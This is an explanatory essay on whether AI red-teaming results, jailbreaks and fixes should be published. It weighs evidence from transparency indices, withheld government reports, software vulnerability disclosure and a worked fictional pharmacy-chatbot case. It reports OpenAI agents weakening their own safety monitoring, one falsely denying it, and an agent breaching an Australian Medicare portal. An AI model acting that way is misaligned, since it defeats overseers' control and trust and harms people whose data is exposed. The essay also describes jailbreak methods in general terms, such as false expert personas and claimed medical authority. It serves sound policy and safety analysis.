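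The failing in the first row is the hardest to excuse, because companies in other industries have long had internal auditors and risk officers, and an AI developer could copy them without new science. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Many promises also included qualifiers such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", even for decisions as serious as pausing development. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown dangers, which is one of the main purposes of open-ended red teaming.

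These grades assess written frameworks, so a careless company could outscore a careful one by publishing a more detailed document. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not match practice, that they mostly checked whether a commitment existed rather than how good it was, and that scoring involves judgement. The grades date from 2025, and companies have revised their frameworks since.

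The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information, from a model's training data to how people use it. In the December 2025 edition, the average score of 13 companies was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had also changed many of the indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. A developer can earn a point for publishing a bad result, so IBM's high score doesn't mean that its models are the hardest to jailbreak.

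The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader than either. Stelling and colleagues describe it as covering 33 indicators in six areas, including many safety practices that frameworks leave out. Independent experts review the evidence and give each company letter grades. The index therefore covers conduct as well as documents, but a single grade can hide large differences between companies. A company that published excellent weapons tests and nothing about bias could get the same C as one that did the reverse. None of the three gradings involves attacking the models to check whether the published results are right.

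### Results that stayed private

Governments also withhold test results. In October 2024 the US standards agency NIST helped run a red-teaming exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Over two days, a few dozen researchers attacked several AI systems, including Meta's Llama and a tool for making video avatars. They found 139 new ways to make the systems produce misinformation, leak personal data or otherwise misbehave, according to Knight (2025) in WIRED's *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety*.

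NIST never published the report. Knight's anonymous sources said it was one of several AI documents that the agency held back for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. The participants had also tested NIST's own guidance on AI risks and found some of its categories too poorly defined to use. That finding may have been a greater loss than the 139 attacks, because other testers who relied on the guidance had to discover the problem themselves, and the systems attacked have changed a lot since then.

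The United States government now does more testing of AI models but releases less information about it. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The public therefore can't tell what a model has to do to pass, or whether officials treat competing companies alike.

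Developers also withhold evidence. On November 5, 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, based partly on the company's internal data. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated progress was about 1.9 times as fast as before, and possibly up to three times as fast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The study involved no attacks on a model, but it leaves readers with the same problem of being unable to see some of the evidence behind a result.

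The redactions matter because the estimate is so close to a doubling. In its September card, Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't crossed a risk threshold, partly on the grounds that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the company's pace of progress. Whether the true figure is 1.9 or 2.1 may depend on evidence that only Anthropic and METR have seen. METR did at least tell readers that the evidence existed and why it was missing. It also criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration. The public version of that report, *Risk Report* (2026), is also redacted and includes a section on the scope of its redactions.

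### OpenAI's reports on its own agents

OpenAI has begun publishing accounts of its agents misbehaving in real work. System cards written before release can't include these incidents. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, also has a separate heading for disclosure.

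Four days after that count, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. As ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. Few companies volunteer such information, which testers could use to design new tests.

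The number of cases doesn't show how often OpenAI's agents misbehave, because the company chooses what to disclose and readers don't know how many tasks the agents completed. It also doesn't show that they behave worse than the agents of a company that discloses nothing. OpenAI also chooses when to disclose. One of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

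California's law might have required OpenAI to report the monitoring cases sooner. The law's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would have to decide whether its agent's false denial met that definition. If it did report the case, the public would see it only as part of the state's anonymised summary, unless OpenAI also published it.

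## The arguments for and against making results public

People who disagree about publishing test results often have different things in mind. An adversarial test produces at least six things that the testers could publish or keep to themselves:

- the fact that the test took place
- the method, including the instructions and the scoring rule
- the score
- the answers that counted as failures
- the attack that produced them
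- the fix

Testers can publish some parts of their work and withhold others, so a good argument for publishing one part may be a bad argument for publishing another. If a tester has got a chatbot to explain how to sabotage a power station, announcing the test gives criminals almost no help, but publishing the method used on the chatbot may let anyone with an account get the same explanation.

### The case for publishing

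One argument for publishing results is that outsiders can find mistakes in them. This assumes that testers make mistakes that matter, that somebody will look for them, and that the published material is detailed enough to reveal them. Feffer and colleagues call results "uninterpretable" without the instructions that produced them. The rerun of the Washington Post's political test supports them, since the critic had to know about the 30-word limit to test its effect. But this is mainly a reason to publish the method and enough answers to check the scoring, because a reader can usually spot a badly designed test without being able to repeat the jailbreak.

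Publication can also stop developers from reporting only favorable results. Barton-Cooper and Gleave worry that developers play down failures. Selective reporting can mislead readers even if every published number is correct. For example, a developer might run ten tests of 50 prompts each on a model that gives harmful answers 2% of the time. Each test has about a 36% chance of finding no harmful answers, so the developer can expect three or four tests to find none. If it publishes four such tests and omits the other six, readers see 200 prompts without a failure and conclude that the harm rate is probably below 1.5%.

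The simplest remedy for missing results is to announce each test before anyone knows the outcome. Kaur compares AI testing with early drug approvals, when a lack of side effects in small trials was taken as evidence of safety. After disasters such as thalidomide, larger trials, registered in advance, came to be required. Announcing an AI test gives attackers very little useful information, and the developer then has to explain any result it doesn't publish.

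Buyers and lawmakers need published scores to compare models. Gray Swan acts on this view by running its tests on new models and publishing every result. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* uses the same kind of comparison to show where lawmakers should step in. This argument depends on the scores being comparable, which is a fairly safe assumption when one organisation gives every model the same test, but not when each developer grades itself by its own rules.

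Other developers may need to repair the same flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to share jailbreaks and repairs routinely, much as companies share crash data from self-driving cars. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) provides some support, because it found that jailbreak detectors did poorly against attacks that appeared after they were trained. Defenders therefore need a steady supply of recent examples. They can get these privately, though, so this is a stronger argument for sharing attacks among developers than for publishing them. But private sharing may leave out small companies and academics.

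Finally, publishing results can help people avoid risks they didn't know about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want users and the wider public to be told that a jailbreak exists once it is safe to do so. This argument is strongest when the user is the person at risk. A parent who learns that a companion chatbot guilt-trips people who try to leave can delete the app. But if a chatbot could help someone attack a power station, people living nearby can't protect themselves by switching to a better-guarded chatbot. They can only press the developer or the government to act. There seems to be no good evidence on how often people change their use of chatbots after reading test results.

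### Whether public scores change what developers do

The best evidence on the effects of publishing results comes from facial analysis software. The *Gender Shades* audit named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, and reported how much worse their products did on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested the companies' products again in *Actionable Auditing*. Within seven months of the audit, all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit hadn't named, had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for the same group.

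This is good evidence that publicity helped, but the named companies weren't chosen at random, and the unnamed ones may have been further behind from the start. Raji and Buolamwini also used the same photographs as the original audit, so the companies could have improved more on those pictures than on others. Buolamwini had co-written that audit and had an interest in showing that it worked.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024) reports that all eight developers scored in both of the first two rounds improved, but by very different amounts. AI21 Labs went from 25 points to 75, while OpenAI went from 48 to 49. Much of the improvement came from companies giving the researchers previously unpublished information. On questions about computing power, for example, the average score rose from 17% to 51%.

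The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell in 2025, but Stanford University (2025) cautions that the criteria had changed, so the fall doesn't prove that companies became more secretive. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index all ranked near the middle. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for the top. If so, public rankings will improve the worst companies more than the best.

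Researchers could test whether publicity also makes models safer by repeating Raji and Buolamwini's comparison, this time measuring jailbreaks or manipulation. They would publish some developers' scores, keep the others private for a few months, and then retest all the developers' models with new prompts. No such study seems to exist.

### The case for holding back

Published tests can end up in the data that developers use to train new models. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason. The argument assumes that a model can learn the right answers to those items without becoming safer in general. The failure of GAO's ready-made prompts is consistent with this assumption, but fixed prompts may also be less effective than a person who adapts to each reply. Good estimates of how much training on public prompts inflates safety scores are hard to find. The argument applies only to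 the exact prompts and answers, not to scores.

Readers also misunderstand scores. Kaur agrees that developers present clean results as if they proved more than they do, but doesn't think developers should hide those results. Kaur wants testers to state exactly which claim a result supports. That seems right, because most misunderstandings come from missing details, such as the number of trials. Withholding a score makes more sense when the test was too small to support the comparison readers will make.

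A third objection is that written records invite lawsuits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers may avoid documenting their models' risks because the record could later help someone prove negligence. They also note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, though it later backed away from that position. The testimony shows that OpenAI worries about liability, but not that any developer has skipped a test for that reason.

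Even if worry about lawsuits does discourage testing, it is a poor reason to keep a finished test private, because a court can often order a company to hand over its internal records. Withholding results can also create legal trouble. The states suing OpenAI, for example, complain mainly that it presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't. A law requiring the tests would deal with the problem better than secrecy, because a developer could no longer protect itself by not testing.

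Publishing results may also help rivals. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting evidence from METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was moving. The argument is plausible for details of how a company trains its models, but competitors can learn very little from a jailbreak score about how to build a better model. The argument applies more to the test itself than to the score, since the test may have taken months to write. Gray Swan and Scale AI sell tests, so keeping the items private protects their business as well as the validity of the results.

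### Do criminals use published jailbreaks?

The most serious objection, which even Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept, is that publishing an attack before the developer has fixed it helps attackers. The argument assumes that attackers read what testers publish, that they couldn't easily find an equally good attack themselves, and that the published attack still works when they try it.

Attackers can find many jailbreak prompts online. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 that people had shared over the course of a year, and one highly effective prompt had been online for more than 240 days. But people share jailbreaks for fun as well as for crime, so we can't tell from this who used them.

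Google has reported some direct evidence of criminal use of publicly available jailbreaks. In January 2025 it described a group that tried several of them on Gemini to get code for a tool that knocks websites offline. Fortune (2025) reports that Google said its safeguards held. Computer Weekly reports that Google had seen only a "handful" of such cases, and that they involved little effort.

More recent reports suggest that serious attackers often don't need a published jailbreak. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes state-linked hackers who told Gemini to act as a security expert and gave it a false story about their research. In February 2026, Google also described underground services that sell access to jailbroken commercial models while claiming to have built their own. One jailbreak can therefore serve many customers who have never read about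 it, so counting the people who copy public prompts may understate the damage.

All of this evidence comes from one company, which can't count the attackers it failed to notice. It suggests only that criminals reuse public jailbreaks but have other methods too. Publishing a trick that is already all over the internet adds little danger, but publishing a new universal jailbreak of a well-guarded model could add a great deal.

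### Do developers fix published jailbreaks?

Several cases suggest that publishing an attack doesn't reliably lead to a quick repair, which makes publication harder to defend. In *Dark LLMs*, Fire, Elbazis and colleagues (2025) found that many leading models were still vulnerable to a jailbreak posted publicly more than seven months earlier. They developed it into a universal jailbreak and reported it to several developers. Some never answered, and others replied that jailbreaks fell outside their bounty programmes. *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* (2023) describes another attack that worked on models released between 2023 and 2025, and says that OpenAI and Google never acknowledged a report sent in December 2023.

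On the other hand, Anthropic took less than three weeks to block the technique that Amazon's researchers had used on Fable 5, with the government watching closely. People who write about how a developer handled their report have usually had a bad experience, so published complaints probably make developers look slower than they are. Nobody appears to have measured how long a representative sample of public jailbreaks kept working, so testers can't yet assume that publishing an attack will get it fixed.

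### What happened in computer security

Researchers have studied the effects of disclosure for much longer in ordinary software than in AI. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that at any given moment a company was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch once the flaw was public. An earlier version of the paper (2006) estimated that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

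A deadline can have a similar effect without immediate disclosure. The researchers at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, had earlier spent more than a decade letting companies decide when to publish. Many repairs took over six months, and some never came. Project Zero gives companies a 90-day deadline instead. Google Project Zero (2019), in a guide it has since updated, reports that by July 2025 companies had repaired 95.5% of 2,131 flaws before it published them. Software companies were getting better at security anyway, so the deadline explains only part of this large improvement.

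Nandkumar, Arora and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that software flaws attracted more attacks on average after they were patched than before. This is probably because attackers could use the patch to find the flaw. Attacks jumped and then declined when the patch was the first public sign of a flaw, but patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks.

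AI has made this problem worse. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, given 18 Firefox patches, turned eight of them into working attacks, the first in just under an hour. The model also wrote eight attacks on Windows flaws, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. Xiao and colleagues work for Anthropic, which benefits from showing what its models can do, but they tested each Firefox attack on both patched and unpatched software and reran each Windows attack on a fresh machine.

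AI also makes it harder to keep a flaw secret while the company works on it. In spring 2026, a researcher agreed with the makers of Linux systems to keep a flaw secret for five days. Other people who had independently found the flaw revealed it within hours, according to The Decoder. Coopersmith (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, quotes a software maintainer who is tempted to assume that anyone can rediscover a flaw found with AI, and to stop keeping such flaws secret. Coopersmith says other maintainers seem to agree.

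### Why jailbreaks are different

Some of these lessons don't apply to AI models. Project Zero argues that publishing an unrepaired software flaw barely helps attackers in the short term, because turning its reports into a real attack takes much more work. But an attacker may be able to copy a jailbreak and use it immediately. Project Zero also publishes the details if a company declines to fix a flaw. A tester shouldn't do that with a jailbreak that produces instructions for biological weapons, even if the developer says that jailbreaks are none of its concern.

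Publishing a fix is usually safer for a chatbot than for software. Software companies have to send a repair to millions of computers, which gives attackers a copy and time to study it. A chatbot developer that adds a filter to its own servers protects all its users at once and doesn't have to show anyone how the filter works. It can therefore publish the date of the repair and the retest results without telling attackers much.

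Delaying publication by 90 days, or even five years, won't stop an attack from working on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. But withholding the attack also protects less than it would for a closed model, because a skilled attacker can remove an open-weight model's refusals anyway.

Disclosure deadlines should work for jailbreaks too, because they put pressure on the developer even if the tester never publishes the attack. The tester can threaten to publish the developer's name, the kind of harm and the date of the report while keeping the prompt private.

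### Middle courses

Gray Swan publishes each model's score and the method behind it but keeps the test items private. This lets buyers compare models and keeps the test useful for the next model. But readers can't check whether the requests were really dangerous, or whether 500 prompts were just 50 ideas, each worded ten ways. Gray Swan could reduce this problem by letting an independent reviewer inspect the items and by publishing the harmless ones when it retires them.

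GAO named the four chatbots it tested, but called them Platforms A to D when describing their outputs. This was reasonable for a study with one test per chatbot, because readers would have treated any named ranking as more reliable than it was. Masking also withheld little useful information, since all four chatbots failed. If only one had failed, masking would have cast suspicion on the other three and left customers of the one that failed unaware that they were at risk.

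**Delayed publication.** A delay gives the developer time to fix a flaw, but users don't know about it in the meantime, and someone else may find it first. Since July 2025, Google's Project Zero has tried to reduce the first problem by publishing the company's name, the product, the date and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but no technical details. Willis (2025), announcing the policy for Project Zero, calls this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". In November 2026, the team's public list, *Reporting Transparency*, included several flaws it had reported to Apple on October 30, with a deadline of January 28.

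The same kind of list could work for jailbreaks. An attacker would learn that a model has a weakness, but could already expect that, because FAR.AI has found universal jailbreaks in models from every frontier developer. The delay has to end, though. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many people who find jailbreaks post them on X instead of signing an agreement that would silence them indefinitely.

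One option is to give a regulator the full results and the public a summary. Europe and California already do versions of this. A regulator with legal powers can then see the dangerous material without the developer having to show it to competitors. But the public has to trust the regulator to read the material carefully and object when something is wrong, so a good summary would include whether the regulator agreed with the developer's conclusion. Wider sharing also has risks. Project Zero normally refuses to give its reports to third parties before publication, because it has seen early sharing lead to leaks and slower repairs.

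The clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would publish counts of flaws and repair times for each model. These figures would give attackers little help and would show which companies ignore reports. But they could mislead, because a company that welcomes reports will receive more of them and may look less safe than one that makes flaws hard to report. Average repair times can also hide the worst cases. If a developer fixes eight flaws in ten days each and leaves two open for 200 days, its average repair time is still ten days, because the average leaves out flaws that haven't been fixed.

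Measuring how quickly companies respond also requires recording the right dates. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) examined public records for 3,756 software flaws with evidence that attackers had used them. Only 590 records gave a repair date. None gave the date the company received a report, so nobody could calculate response times. AI developers could avoid this problem by publishing the dates of the report, the reply and any repair for every serious jailbreak, including those they haven't fixed.

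### A worked disclosure decision

Testers found that Harbour Pharmacy's fictional chatbot approved a dose above the maximum on the leaflet in 12 of 600 conversations. Nine of those came from the 300 conversations with broad instructions, and three from the 300 with narrow ones. In ten of the 12, the tester had falsely claimed medical authority. The chatbot also declined 4 of 100 ordinary questions.

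The testers gave the pharmacy their results on 29 March, and the pharmacy added a filter. Before the filter, 38 of 200 software-generated variations on the successful attacks had worked, and afterwards two did. But the chatbot now declined seven of the 100 ordinary questions. The company that makes the underlying model confirmed that the weakness was in the model, so other businesses' chatbots might have it too.

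| Part | What the testers publish | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| That the test took place | A notice on 1 March, before testing starts, saying that a report will follow | The pharmacy can't quietly drop a bad result. |
| Method | The full instructions, definition of failure and scoring rules, on 28 April | Other pharmacies can reuse them, and they contain nothing that an impatient customer wouldn't think of. |
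| Score | 12 of 600, with the results for each set of instructions, and the refusals of ordinary questions, on 28 April | Readers need the counts to judge how strong the evidence is. |
| Failed answers | Three examples on 28 April, without the medicines' names or doses. The developer gets all 12 privately. | Readers can see what counted as a failure, but someone at risk of self-harm doesn't get a dose. |
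| Attack | Only its general class, on 28 April. The exact wording stays private. | It may still work on other businesses' chatbots. |
| Fix | The date of the repair and the results before and after it, on 28 April, but not the filter's rules | Customers can see that it helped, that it isn't perfect, and that it made the chatbot less useful. |

The pharmacy wants to advertise the chatbot as "98% safe". The testers should object, because the 2% failure rate comes from tests by people who were trying to make the chatbot fail. It doesn't measure how often an ordinary customer would get dangerous advice.

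The hardest decision is when to name the underlying model. If the testers name it on 28 April, other businesses can check their own chatbots, but people looking for a weak model will also know which one to try. The testers give the developer 90 days from 29 March and ask it to warn its business customers privately. On 27 June they will name the model and say whether the developer has fixed it. A pharmacy that never receives the private warning will not learn for three months that its chatbot might be approving overdoses. The testers accept this delay because the developer can repair the model for every business at once. If they learn before the deadline that the weakness has hurt someone, they will name the model immediately.
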